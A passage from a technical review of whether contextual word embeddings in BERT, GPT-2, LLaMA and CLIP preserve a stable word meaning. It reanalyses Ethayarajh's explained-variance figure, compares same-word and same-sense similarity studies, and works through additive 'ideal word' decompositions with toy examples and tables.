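Average MEV, the third measure, was less than 5% in every layer of every model after subtracting the baseline. In ELMo and BERT it was below 5% even without the subtraction. Only GPT-2 had a sizeable raw MEV, about 30% in layers 2 to 11, which Ethayarajh attributed to its extreme anisotropy. For many words the raw value was lower than the baseline. Ethayarajh took the result as an upper limit because MEV measures how much the best possible static embedding could explain. A GloVe vector, which is not chosen to maximize explained variance, would generally explain less.

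Another result in the study is hard to reconcile with this. Ethayarajh used each word's first principal component, the direction whose share of the variance MEV measures, as a static embedding for the word. The vectors from BERT's first layer beat GloVe on seven of nine standard benchmarks and FastText, another set of static embeddings, on six. The table shows some of these results. SimLex-999 contains people's ratings of how similar two words are, MEN contains ratings of how related they are, and the Google and MSR sets consist of analogy questions.

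| Static vectors from | SimLex-999 | Google analogies | MSR analogies | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.312 | 0.216 |
| FastText | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.289 | 0.239 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.236 | 0.389 | 0.200 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.233 | 0.184 | 0.307 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.174 | 0.052 | 0.081 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.140 | 0.020 | 0.021 | −0.009 |

GloVe's analogy score is far below the 75% reported in its original paper, so the scores are mainly useful for comparison within the table. Lower layers did better than upper ones, as expected if they contain less context. GPT-2 did badly throughout.

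It would be surprising if a direction that accounts for less than 5% of BERT's vectors for a word summarized the word better than GloVe does. This could happen if that small component carried all the lexical information and the rest were context, but a simpler explanation is that the 5% figure does not measure the direction's share of the vectors.

### Why the 5% figure cannot come from the printed formula

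The printed formula for MEV uses the word's vectors as they are, without first subtracting their mean. This sets a lower limit on the result. Consider the direction in which the mean vector points. The average squared projection onto that direction is at least the square of the average projection, and the average projection is just the length of the mean. The best direction can only do better. So for $n$ vectors of equal length with unadjusted self-similarity $S$,

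$$\text{MEV} \;\geq\; \frac{|\text{mean vector}|^2}{|\text{vector}|^2} = \frac{1 + (n-1)\,S}{n}$$

For a word with many contexts, the right-hand side is almost equal to $S$. If a word's vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.67, the same-sense average for BERT's last layer, its MEV must be about 0.67 or more. The toy "bank" has exactly the minimum MEV, (1 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.94.

The reported values are well below this limit. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, even random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, and Ethayarajh found that a word's vectors resemble each other more than they resemble those of other words. A word's raw MEV should therefore be above 0.6, twice the reported 30%, if its vectors are similar in length. The discrepancy is even clearer in ELMo's input layer, where a word's vector is identical in all contexts and its MEV by the printed formula is therefore exactly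 1.

For BERT, one can calculate the limit without assuming that the vectors have equal lengths. MEV cannot be lower than $M/Q$, where $Q$ is the mean squared length of a token's vectors and $M$ is the squared length of their mean. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira list both quantities for 34 tokens in layer 6, and the ratio ranges from 0.49 for "once" (239.9 / 494.1) to 0.83 for "winked" (404.5 / 485.6). They used the uncased version of BERT and text from novels, but these differences could hardly lower 0.49 to 0.05.

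The most likely explanation is that the computation subtracted the mean at some point. The MMiDS textbook's *Application* describes this as the first step of standard principal component analysis, and Ethayarajh describes MEV in words as the variance explained by the first principal component. According to *The Effect of Data Centering on PCA Models* (Gallagher, O'Sullivan and Palacios, 2020), if the mean is left in, the first component has to account for it as well, and so appears to capture much more "variance".

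An artificial word shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it has 100 contexts, and its vector in each is the sum of a constant part and a new part. The constant part has 3 as its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The new part has length 1 and is perpendicular to the first axis and to the new parts in all the other contexts.

- Each vector has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, and any two have a dot product of 9. The self-similarity is 0.9.
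- Without centring, the squared singular values are 901 once and 1 ninety-nine times. The MEV is 901 / 1000, or 0.90.
- With centring, the constant part disappears. What remains is spread evenly over 99 directions, and the MEV is 1 / 99, or about 0.01.

So a single direction "explains" either 90% or 1% of the same 100 vectors, depending on whether they are centred first. If the constant part were 300 instead of 3, the vectors would be almost identical, but the centred value would still be 1%.

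Haket and Daniels (2024), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, used the measures to study how people use philosophically interesting words in recorded conversations, and they explicitly define MEV on centred vectors. For "duty" in the last layer of the large version of BERT, they obtained an MEV of 0.06 and an adjusted self-similarity of 0.17, the lowest of their 24 words. The unadjusted self-similarity must be at least about as high, so the uncentred MEV of "duty" cannot be much below 0.17 and is probably far higher. A centred calculation therefore gives values close to those in the 2019 study, on a model of the same family. Haket and Daniels also keep the original interpretation, that a low MEV makes a static embedding a poor substitute for contextual ones, but this doesn't follow when the vectors are centred. The uncentred formula is also still in use. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025)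 gives it as a measure of anisotropy, with high values meaning that a single direction dominates.

The explanation is still an inference from the numbers, since Ethayarajh's definition does not mention centring, and the benchmark results complicate it. With full centring, the first principal component is the direction in which a word's vectors differ most from one another, and it would be surprising if that direction were good at analogies. The word's average vector, which is roughly what the uncentred calculation finds, is a much more plausible candidate. A mixed procedure would fit both results. It would find the best direction without centring, then report the vectors' variance around their mean along that direction as a share of their total variance around the mean. For the artificial word, this share would be zero.

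### What the figure can show

The cosine similarities for BERT and GPT-2 show that the best single direction captures more than 5% of the squared length of a word's vectors, so the 5% reported for these models cannot have come from the printed formula. If it had, it would be strong evidence that context leaves no fixed vector.

If the vectors were centred, the figure describes only how a word's vectors scatter around their average. A value below 5% means that the scatter has no dominant direction, but it doesn't show how large the average is compared with the scatter, which we would need to know to judge a static embedding. Ethayarajh's statement that a word without any contextualization would have an MEV of 100% would also fail in this case, since identical vectors have no variance to explain and the ratio becomes 0/0.

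The centred figure would still be evidence against a short list of senses. If a model used exactly $K$ fixed vectors for a word, the centred vectors would span at most $K - 1$ directions, and the best of these would explain at least $1/(K-1)$ of the variance. An MEV under 5% would therefore require more than twenty vectors. The figure would also limit a looser version of the idea, in which each sense is a cloud of points. With two senses, the difference between the centres of the clouds lies along a single line, so it could account for at most 5% of the variance, and the rest would be scatter within the senses. But these figures are averages over words, so they are compatible with clear clusters for particular words such as "die". On the mixed procedure, the figure would have no bearing on senses, because even the two toy vectors for "bank", the shortest possible list, would score zero.

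The number of contexts also affects MEV. When a word has only five vectors, the best single direction explains at least 20% of their variance without centring and at least 25% with it, in any model. The average MEV can fall below 5% only if words with more than twenty contexts count heavily toward it. Those words include the stopwords, whose vectors vary the most.

A better measure of how much of a word's vector is fixed is the squared length lost when every occurrence is replaced by the word's average. In Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's data, the loss is 51% for "once" and 17% for "winked". However, part of what remains is the offset that anisotropy gives to all words, which is not specific to either word. Wang and Zhang's averages for the last layer of BERT can be used to roughly separate this shared offset from the word's own share. Random words have a cosine similarity of 0.47, so about 47%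 of the squared length is common to all words. Occurrences of the same word in the same sense have a similarity of 0.67, which adds about 20% that is specific to that word in that sense. The remaining 33% changes from one occurrence to the next. By this estimate, context contributes more than the word does, which is the best support these measurements offer for the view that context leaves no fixed vector, but the word's own share is still considerable.

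## The case that a word keeps a stable core across contexts

By the rough estimate above, about 20% of a BERT vector's squared length is specific to the word in its particular sense. The estimate compares occurrences that share both word and sense, so it can't show which of the two that share belongs to. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) separated them and found that, in all nine transformers tested, sharing a word made two occurrences more alike than sharing a meaning did. So something about a word does stay constant across contexts. It is less clear whether this should be called a meaning, since "bank" keeps it whether the word refers to a riverside or a lender.

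### Same word or same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa studied neurons, the numbers that a feed-forward network computes between its two layers, and did not set out to defend stable meanings. When one neuron responds to several unrelated things, researchers often conclude that the model has too few neurons to give each concept its own. Ait Hou and Hwa suspected that many of these neurons instead respond to a single word, such as "bank", in any of its senses.

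They sorted pairs of sentences by whether the target words match in form and in meaning:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money), "bank" (money) | "bank" (money), "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money), "lender" | "lender", "riverside" |

The test words were 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, from a collection of texts in which people had labelled words with their dictionary senses. The models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA-2-70B, with 70 billion. For each kind of pair, the study computed $S$, the average cosine similarity between the neuron activations at the two target words. The *lexical contribution ratio* is

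$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{word only}} - S_{\text{meaning only}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}}$$

Suppose sharing a word adds $F$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $M$, whether or not the pair shares the other. The ratio $R_{\text{lex}}$ is then $(F - M)/(F + M)$, which is 0 if the two matter equally and 1 if only the word matters. The word's share of the total effect is $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$.

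In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from 87% to about 65%. The ratio does not always decline steadily. In LLaMA-2-13B, it drops from 0.91 to 0.26 by layer 10, climbs to 0.48 at layer 20 and ends at 0.26. But the ratio stays above zero in every layer of every model. Much of the labelled text dates from the 1960s, but three of the models gave the same result on 20 nouns from Wikipedia.

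The shares are accurate only to the extent that the two effects add up. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the departure from additivity is below 0.04 in all models. That is fairly small for GPT-2, but in LLaMA-2-70B it could be nearly as large as the difference between same-word pairs (0.117) and same-meaning pairs (0.076), which is 0.041. The order of the two is still reliable for LLaMA-2-70B, but the exact ratio of 0.45 is not.

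These figures describe neurons, but hidden states probably follow the same order, because they are sums of attention and feed-forward outputs, and the outputs of the attention heads followed it too. Sparse autoencoders provide a more direct test of hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" out of many thousands, ideally with one concept per feature. Among the features active for an ambiguous word in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18–36% responded about equally to both senses, and a dictionary of features four times as large made little difference.

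However, some of these features aren't specific to any one word. One of them responds to 232 of the ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form, but a feature that responds alike to "foot" and "church" can't identify either of them. The share of features that identify a word is therefore presumably smaller than the 18–36% that don't depend on its sense.

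The study also looked for the word-specific part in a small number of directions. For 62 words, it took the difference between the word's average activations and those of a synonym, then found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 of these directions, less than 1% of the dimensions, cut the ratio by 37% in GPT-2 (from 0.65 to 0.41) and by 51% in Pythia-1B (from 0.59 to 0.29). The gap between same-word and same-meaning similarity shrank more, by 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. With 50 directions removed, synonyms were more alike than two senses of one word.

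The apparent compact, removable core is partly a product of the method. The removed directions are those in which words differ from their synonyms, so removing them necessarily brings synonyms closer together. The paper's breakdown is also confusing because it reports same-word similarity rising and synonym similarity falling, which would widen the gap between them. The numbers add up only if both signs are reversed. In that case, most of the change comes from synonyms becoming more similar, and the similarity between two senses of the same word falls by only 0.019 in GPT-2.

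### Some words absorb more context than others

The 2019 study found that stopwords such as "the" and "of" had some of the most variable vectors, and attributed this to the variety of their contexts. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed that variety by placing 800 words in the same 128 sentence templates. Some words' hidden states still varied more than others', and words that carried little information of their own varied most.

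To measure how much information a word carries, Cho and colleagues put it into 150 questions with fixed answer options, such as "male" and "female" for a question about gender. They scored the word by how far the model's probabilities for the answers were from the average over all 800 words. Names of famous people, such as "Newton", tended to score higher than ordinary first names, and rare words higher than frequent ones.

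They then computed the self-similarity of each word's hidden states across the 128 templates. In most layers of most of the ten models, words with more information had more similar hidden states. The models included BERT and several recent causal decoders, such as Qwen3.6-27B and OLMo 3-32B. Because some templates make nonsense with some words and rare names often consist of several tokens, the team repeated the analysis with only grammatical sentences and with only two-token words, and found the same pattern.

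So the variability of "the" and "of" probably comes partly from the words themselves, which have little content to preserve. This limits what one can infer from stopwords about other words. An average that weights function words heavily will understate how stable a word like "Newton" is.

Function words may have a different kind of stability. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, checked whether the vectors that point in nearly the same direction as a given token's vector are longer or shorter than the others in the text. In the early layers of five models, these vectors tended to be shorter when the token was a function word, and this pattern correlated with word type at up to 0.8. A function word's vector can thus vary a great deal and still keep its place relative to the vectors around it. But function words share this property as a class, so it does not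 distinguish "the" from "of".

A word's effect on other words is less constant. Cho and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the state from another run. They saved the state of "who" after a noun such as "man", put it into a run where "who" occurs without the noun, and measured how much the model's answers changed. Animate nouns affected "who" more than they affected "which", and male names affected "he" more than they affected "she". A noun's effect therefore depends on the word it affects, so a stable core in "man" doesn't guarantee that "man" contributes the same thing to every sentence.

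### Splitting a hidden state into its sources

Similarity measures compare finished vectors and leave open where their contents came from. Since a transformer builds each vector by addition, one can also follow the computation and keep the ingredients apart. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, showed that a contextual embedding in a BERT-type model is exactly a sum of four terms:

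$$e = i + h + f + c$$

Here $i$ is the input vector (including its position), $h$ is the total output of the attention heads, and $f$ is the total output of the feed-forward networks, all rescaled by the later layers. The last term, $c$, combines the biases, learned offsets that the model adds regardless of the text. The share of a term $t$ is its dot product with the whole vector $e$, divided by the squared length of $e$, or $e \cdot t / |e|^2$. The four shares sum to 1.

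For example, the toy "bank" in the river sentence has the input vector (1, 1). Attention adds (1.5, 0.5) and the feed-forward step adds (1, 0). The sum is (3.5, 1.5), and its squared length is 14.5.

- Input: (1, 1) · (3.5, 1.5) = 5, a share of 0.345.
- Attention: (1.5, 0.5) · (3.5, 1.5) = 6, a share of 0.414.
- Feed-forward: (1, 0) · (3.5, 1.5) = 3.5, a share of 0.241.

In BERT, the input term dominates at first but drops to 0.045 by the last layer. The attention term never averages above 0.3, while the feed-forward term is at 0.4 or above in most layers. The biases make up as much as 23% of the final vector, and Mickus and colleagues suggest that they cause part of BERT's anisotropy by pushing all vectors toward the same region.

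A share of 4.5% does not rule out a stable core, because it leaves out much of what the word itself contributes. Part of what attention adds comes from the token's own vector, as in the toy example, where half of the attention weight for "bank" was on "bank" itself. The feed-forward networks also process the word and can add vectors specific to it. Measuring the word's contribution therefore requires sorting by source token instead of by component.

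*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) does this for one attention step at a time. Let $F_i(x_j)$ be the vector that token $j$ contributes to the new vector of token $i$, counting attention, the carried-over old vector and normalization. The mixing ratio compares what comes from other tokens with what comes from the token itself:

$$r_i = \frac{\left|\sum_{j \neq i} F_i(x_j)\right|}{\left|\sum_{j \neq i} F_i(x_j)\right| + \left|F_i(x_i)\right|}$$

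In the toy "bank" example, the context contributes 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 0), which has a length of 1. "Bank" contributes 1.5 times its old vector, or (1.5, 1.5), which has a length of 2.12. The mixing ratio is 1 / (1 + 2.12), or 0.32, even though attention gave "river" a weight of 0.5.

In real models, the two ways of counting differ far more. The average mixing ratio was 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, while attention weights alone would give about 97%. In BERT, frequent words took in more context than rare ones, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between mixing ratio and frequency rank (rank 1 is the most common word). This pattern fits the later finding of Cho and colleagues, but it did not hold in smaller versions of BERT.

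A mixing ratio of 18.8% per layer is compatible with the small input term at the end because the mixing compounds. If each of 12 layers kept 81.2% of what it received, about 8% of the original would be left, though this calculation is crude because vector lengths don't multiply this way. In the upper layers, what a token keeps from its own position also contains context from the layers below. The ratio therefore shows that each layer changes a vector gradually, but not that the word's own contribution survives to the top.

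The 2021 ratio also leaves out the feed-forward network, whose non-linear step can strengthen some contributions and weaken others. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) extended the method to this step in 11 versions of BERT and RoBERTa and in two small causal decoders, GPT-2 and OPT. They ranked the contributions before and after the step and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation, which is zero if nothing changes. The change averaged 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. The feed-forward networks often strengthened links between pieces of one word or parts of a fixed expression, such as "soap" and "opera", but the surrounding steps partly undid these changes.

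If feed-forward networks were linear, the contextual embedding would be a weighted sum of linearly transformed input vectors, and context would affect only the weights. Mickus and colleagues found that the best linear substitutes for BERT's feed-forward networks leave 30–60% of the variance in the networks' outputs unexplained. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured the effect on prediction. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the network of any single layer from 2 to 15 with a linear map raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.6–2.5%. But in Pythia-2.8B, the same change in the first layer raised perplexity about sixfold. Prediction seems to depend little on the non-linear part in most layers, but heavily in a few.

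### Does the word survive in newer models?

The shares and mixing ratios above come from models from 2018 to 2022. More recent work continues this approach, though not always with the same measures. For instance, *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) separates the attention and feed-forward updates in Pythia-410M to allow interventions on each.

Balogh split the vectors of GPT-2 Medium into the input token vector and everything else. The token vector's length stays at about 3.1, while the length of the rest grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23. The cosine between the two parts is about −0.35, which Balogh takes as a sign that context actively overwrites the token's identity. If that cosine holds in both layers, the token vector's share, as Mickus and colleagues define it, falls from about 8% to roughly zero.

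The inference that the layers overwrite the token vector is doubtful. Balogh appears to use vectors that the model has already normalized, and to subtract the token vector without rescaling it. Even if a normalized vector were unrelated and perpendicular to the token vector, the remainder after subtraction would point partly the opposite way. In layer 23, the remainder's cosine with the token vector would be −3.1 / 9.7, or −0.32, close to the reported value. The token vector is no longer detectable by then, but the layers may have added much larger vectors to it instead of removing it.

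There is better evidence of erasure in Llama 3.1 70B. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compared the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the residual stream. Contributions from layers in the first half tend to point against the stream, and this pattern changes abruptly in the middle of the network. Some engineers treat the loss of the token's identity as a fault to repair. *TIDE* (2026) proposes supplying that identity again at every layer, because the standard design adds it only once, at the input.

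However, a model can lose the original token vector and still encode which word it is processing. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a probe (a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states) to identify the current token at each layer. They used versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two models built to produce sentence vectors. The probe did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the top.

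Because the probe applies one linear map to every sentence, it can succeed only if a word affects the hidden state in a similar way across contexts. A successful probe is therefore more informative than the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely have different hidden states. Their result implies that one could in principle recover the words from the state, but the information might take a different form in each context.

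Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether shared words mislead comparisons of whole sentences. They used triplets like "a black cat on a white chair", a paraphrase of it, and "a white cat on a black chair", which has the same words but a different meaning. A model passes if the first two are closest. The two sentence-vector models were nearly perfect when the third sentence changed a name, but struggled when it changed only a colour, size or relation. Failures occurred throughout the models, but were most common in the middle layers and less common in the upper ones. The probe had most trouble naming the token in the middle layers, so word form can affect similarity even where it is hard for the probe to identify.

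### A trace of the word may not be a meaning

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that words have a stable meaning inside the model, because whatever the two senses of "bank" share can't be the meaning of either one. Ait Hou and Hwa themselves say that neurons responding to all of a word's senses probably encode the word before the model has determined which sense applies. The ratio is 0.71 to 0.89 for the input token vectors, and in GPT-2 the neurons' ratio falls below that of the input vectors from the second layer on. On this view, the core comes mostly from the input vectors, and the layers gradually weaken it.

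The split by Mickus and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained classifiers to identify word senses from each of the four terms. With the input term, the classifiers were at best barely more accurate than always guessing a word's most frequent sense, which gives 57% accuracy, because that term is almost the same for every occurrence of a word. Attention was the most useful single term, which means that the information about the sense comes largely from the other words.

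There is also some evidence, though inconclusive, that the constant part has little effect on a model's predictions. In GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of selected neurons with their averages for 53 words. When they did this to one group of neurons that responded to only one of a word's senses, perplexity rose by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on the others. Replacing neurons that did not distinguish between senses changed perplexity by less than 0.2 on either set of sentences. But a probe could identify the word with about 85% accuracy from any group of neurons, including randomly chosen ones. The word's identity is therefore still present in other neurons when one group is replaced, so the small effect does not show that the model can do without it.

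Defenders of a stable core can answer that ambiguous words are the least favourable test of their view. The study chose words whose two senses are far apart, whereas "Newton" and "petitioner" have only one sense. If a word has one meaning, a constant trace of the word can serve as a pointer to that meaning, much as the token vector does in Grindrod's account. Sharing a meaning without sharing a word also made neurons more alike. By the additive formula, the share of meaning in GPT-2 grows from 13% in the first layer to about 35% in the last.

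That growing share would be the best evidence for a stable meaning if it came from the words themselves. But two natural sentences about lending are likely to share other words, such as "loan" and "account", and "bank" and "lender" could become more alike just by absorbing information from those words. A cleaner test, suggested by the templates of Cho and colleagues, would put synonyms and unrelated words into templates on different topics. If "bank" in a sentence about the weather were still closer to "lender" in a sentence about football than to "violin" in that same football sentence, the surrounding text could not explain the difference.

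## The case that contextual embeddings are approximately sums of parts

The vector for a whole phrase can be the sum of a fixed vector for the colour and a fixed vector for the object, even if the vector for the word "green" changes with every noun that follows it. This requires only that each colour and each object has the same total effect on the phrase vector, whatever it is combined with. Trager and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings often come close to such sums, and worked out the mathematics behind them. They studied one vector per phrase in an image-text model, so their results are limited evidence about the hidden state of a single word and are not direct evidence about language models such as GPT.

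### What makes a set of embeddings additive

Take several lists of options, such as three colours and two objects. A combination $z = (z_1, \dots, z_k)$ picks one option from each list, and the model gives each combination a vector $u_z$. The set of vectors is additive ("decomposable" in the paper) if every option has a vector of its own such that, for all combinations,

$$u_z = u_{z_1} + \dots + u_{z_k}$$

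Additivity is a property of the whole set. Anyone can split a single phrase vector into two pieces, but it is a real restriction that the same "green" has to serve in both "green bike" and "green house". Here is a toy set that meets it:

| | bike | house |
|---|---|---|
| blue | (0, 1) | (2, 5) |
| red | (1, 1) | (3, 5) |
| green | (5, 1) | (7, 5) |

Changing "bike" to "house" adds (2, 4) in every row, and changing "red" to "green" adds (4, 0) in both columns. Trager and colleagues prove that a set is additive if and only if it has this pattern, meaning that the difference between two of its vectors does not depend on the parts they share. If the set is additive, the shared parts cancel when one vector is subtracted from another. Conversely, if the set has this pattern, changing one part at a time from any starting combination adds steps that each depend only on the part that changed, so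 every vector is the starting vector plus one step per part. The king and queen equation is the same condition for four words.

Additive sets also take up few dimensions. If list $i$ has $n_i$ options, the vectors span at most

$$1 + \sum_i (n_i - 1)$$

dimensions: one for the starting vector, and one for each alternative to the starting option in each list. Six arbitrary vectors can span six dimensions, but an additive set of three colours and two objects spans at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For large sets the restriction is severe. With 115 adjectives and 245 objects, 28,175 phrase vectors would have to fit into 359 dimensions, less than half of the 768 in the version of CLIP that the study used. However, meeting the limit is not enough. Any set of two-number vectors meets it, additive or not.

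The separate vectors are not yet unique. One can add (1, 0) to every colour and subtract it from both objects without changing any of the sums, so the vector for "green" means nothing by itself. Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by taking out the mean $u_0$ of all combinations and requiring the vectors in each list to sum to zero:

$$u_z = u_0 + u_{z_1} + \dots + u_{z_k}, \qquad \sum_{z_i} u_{z_i} = 0 \ \text{ for each list } i$$

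Only one set of vectors satisfies this, and the paper calls them ideal words. In the toy table the mean is (3, 3). The ideal words are (−2, 0) for "blue", (−1, 0) for "red", (3, 0) for "green", (−1, −2) for "bike" and (1, 2) for "house". "Green house" is then (3, 3) + (3, 0) + (1, 2) = (7, 5), which matches the table. The ideal word for "green" describes how green things differ from the average of the three colours, so a longer list of colours would change it.

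### Averaging gives the best sum

"Green house" also suggests a glass building for plants. Suppose this raises the second number of its vector from 5 to 11. Changing "bike" to "house" now adds (2, 4) after "blue" or "red" but (2, 10) after "green", so the set is no longer additive.

Trager and colleagues prove that plain averaging finds the additive set with the smallest total squared error. The ideal word for an option is the average of all the phrases that contain it, minus the overall mean:

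$$u_{\text{green}} = \frac{u_{\text{green bike}} + u_{\text{green house}}}{2} - u_0$$

The mean is now (3, 4). The two "green" phrases average (6, 6), so the ideal word for "green" is (3, 2). The three "house" phrases average (4, 7), which gives (1, 3) for "house". The best sum for "green house" is therefore (3, 4) + (3, 2) + (1, 3) = (7, 9).

| Phrase | Actual vector | Best sum | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
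| blue bike | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| red bike | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| green bike | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | (0, −2) |
| blue house | (2, 5) | (2, 6) | (0, −1) |
| red house | (3, 5) | (3, 6) | (0, −1) |
| green house | (7, 11) | (7, 9) | (0, 2) |

The interaction is what remains after subtracting the best sum. It adds up to zero for each colour and for each object, so changing the sum by any amount per colour or per object cancels none of the interaction and only adds error. In the example, the interaction accounts for 12 of the 112 units of squared distance from the mean, or 11%. Only one phrase is unusual, but averaging spreads its effect over all six.

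The proposition also allows weights. If nearly all the weight goes to "house", the ideal word for "green" is roughly "green house" minus the average house, or (3, 4). If it goes to "bike", the ideal word is roughly (3, 0). An ideal word is therefore an average over contexts, and the choice of contexts determines how much of the meaning of "greenhouse" the ideal word for "green" includes. This vector is not the embedding of the actual word "green", and there may be no text that has it as an embedding.

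### Why training might produce sums

Nothing so far explains why a trained network should have additive vectors. Trager and colleagues find a reason in the way CLIP calculates probabilities. One network turns captions into vectors $u$ and another turns images into vectors $v$. For a given image, the probability of each candidate caption is

$$p(z \mid v) = \frac{e^{u_z \cdot v}}{\sum_{z'} e^{u_{z'} \cdot v}}$$

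This form is log-linear: apart from a term that is the same for all candidates, the logarithm of the probability is a dot product with the caption's vector. Logarithms turn products into sums, and independent probabilities multiply. The paper proves that the caption vectors are additive exactly when the parts are conditionally independent given any image, so that, for example, $p(\text{green, house} \mid v) = p(\text{green} \mid v)\, p(\text{house} \mid v)$. In outline:

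1. If the vectors are additive, $e^{u_z \cdot v}$ is a constant times a factor for the colour times a factor for the object. Normalizing turns the two factors into two separate probabilities.
2. If the parts are independent, $\log p(z \mid v)$ is a colour term plus an object term. These terms cancel in the combination $(u_{\text{green house}} - u_{\text{green bike}} - u_{\text{red house}} + u_{\text{red bike}}) \cdot v$, which is therefore zero.
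3. That holds for every image. If the image vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. So "house" minus "bike" gives the same difference for green as for red, and the set is additive.

The toy vectors illustrate this connection. With the vectors in the first table, green is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as probable as red for an image with the vector (0.5, 0.1), whether the object is a bike or a house. Changing the "green house" vector raises the ratio to $e^{2.6}$, or about 13.5, for houses but leaves it at 7.4 for bikes.

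Conditional independence is plausible for a photo of a single object. The photo shows both the object and its colour, so learning that the caption says "bike" adds no information about the colour. The assumption fails for a photo of a red bike in front of a blue house. If the captions "red bike" and "blue house" each have a probability of one half, then so do the words "red" and "house", and independence would give "red house" a probability of one quarter when it should be about zero.

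The theorem concerns the model's own probabilities. It explains why additive vectors would arise if the training captions had this independence and the model learned it well, but it does not establish that such vectors arise in practice.

### When an imperfect sum still predicts correctly

Picking the right caption requires a weaker condition than independence. It is enough that, for a given image, the most probable colour is the same whichever object one assumes, and vice versa. Trager and colleagues call this mode-disentangled and prove that replacing every caption vector with its best sum then leaves the chosen caption unchanged. This holds because, apart from a constant, the image's dot product with an ideal word is the average of its dot products with all the captions containing that word, so a colour that gives the highest dot product for every object also gives the highest average.

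The altered toy set is an example. For the image (0.5, 0.1), green is a better match than the other colours with both objects, and "house" is a better match than "bike" with all three colours. Classifiers built from the actual vectors and from the best sums both give "green house", even though the sum for that phrase is off by 2. A classifier built from sums can therefore match one built from the actual vectors even when those vectors are clearly not additive, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence of additivity.

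A stricter condition requires the whole ranking of colours to be the same for every object, and the whole ranking of objects to be the same for every colour. If this holds for image vectors in every direction, the caption vectors must be exactly additive. "Green house" minus "red house" and "green bike" minus "red bike" would have positive dot products with the same image vectors, so they must point the same way, and applying the condition to objects as well forces them to be equally long. Real image vectors do not point in every direction, so in practice the condition favours additivity but does not guarantee it.

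### From captions to next words

A language model also ends with a softmax over dot products between the final hidden state $h$ of the last token and a fixed output vector $e_w$ for each possible next word $w$. Trager and colleagues say that much of their argument applies here too. How much of it applies depends on where one looks for the parts.

The theorem applies directly if the next words take the place of the captions. The output vectors of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" are additive if royalty and gender are independent given any preceding text. But output vectors are static embeddings, so this result does not cover contextual ones.

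For contextual embeddings, the parts must lie in the preceding text, as in "the green house has". The normalizing term now differs from one phrase to the next, so only the ratios between next words matter. By the same reasoning as before, the hidden states are additive exactly when, for every pair of next words $w$ and $w'$,

$$\log \frac{p(w \mid \text{colour, object})}{p(w' \mid \text{colour, object})}$$

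is a colour term plus an object term (provided that the differences between output vectors span the space). "Green" would have to multiply the odds of "tomatoes" against "pedals" by the same factor after "house" as after "bike". It is hard to see why ordinary text would obey such a rule in general, though it may come close for many phrases.

The argument also applies only to the last hidden state before the output, not to the middle layers or to the states of "green" and "house" themselves. Those cases have to be measured. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), which decomposes language models' hidden states, reports that the interaction between a word and its class is near zero at the input and 0.05 to 0.24 in higher layers.

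### Ideal words in CLIP

The 2023 experiments used ViT-L/14, a publicly available version of CLIP. Two of the image collections have labels that pair an attribute with an object. MIT-States has 115 adjectives and 245 objects, and UT Zappos has 16 materials and 12 types of shoe. The usual method compares each image with a caption for every pair, such as "an image of a sliced banana". Trager and colleagues compared this with two methods that need less computation because they score the attribute and the object separately. One uses texts such as "image of a sliced object" and "image of a banana". The other uses ideal words, which they obtained by averaging the vectors of the pair captions.

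| Dataset and method | Vectors | Pair correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, all pairs | 28,175 | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States, real words | 360 | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States, ideal words | 360 | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos, all pairs | 192 | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT Zappos, real words | 28 | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT Zappos, ideal words | 28 | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

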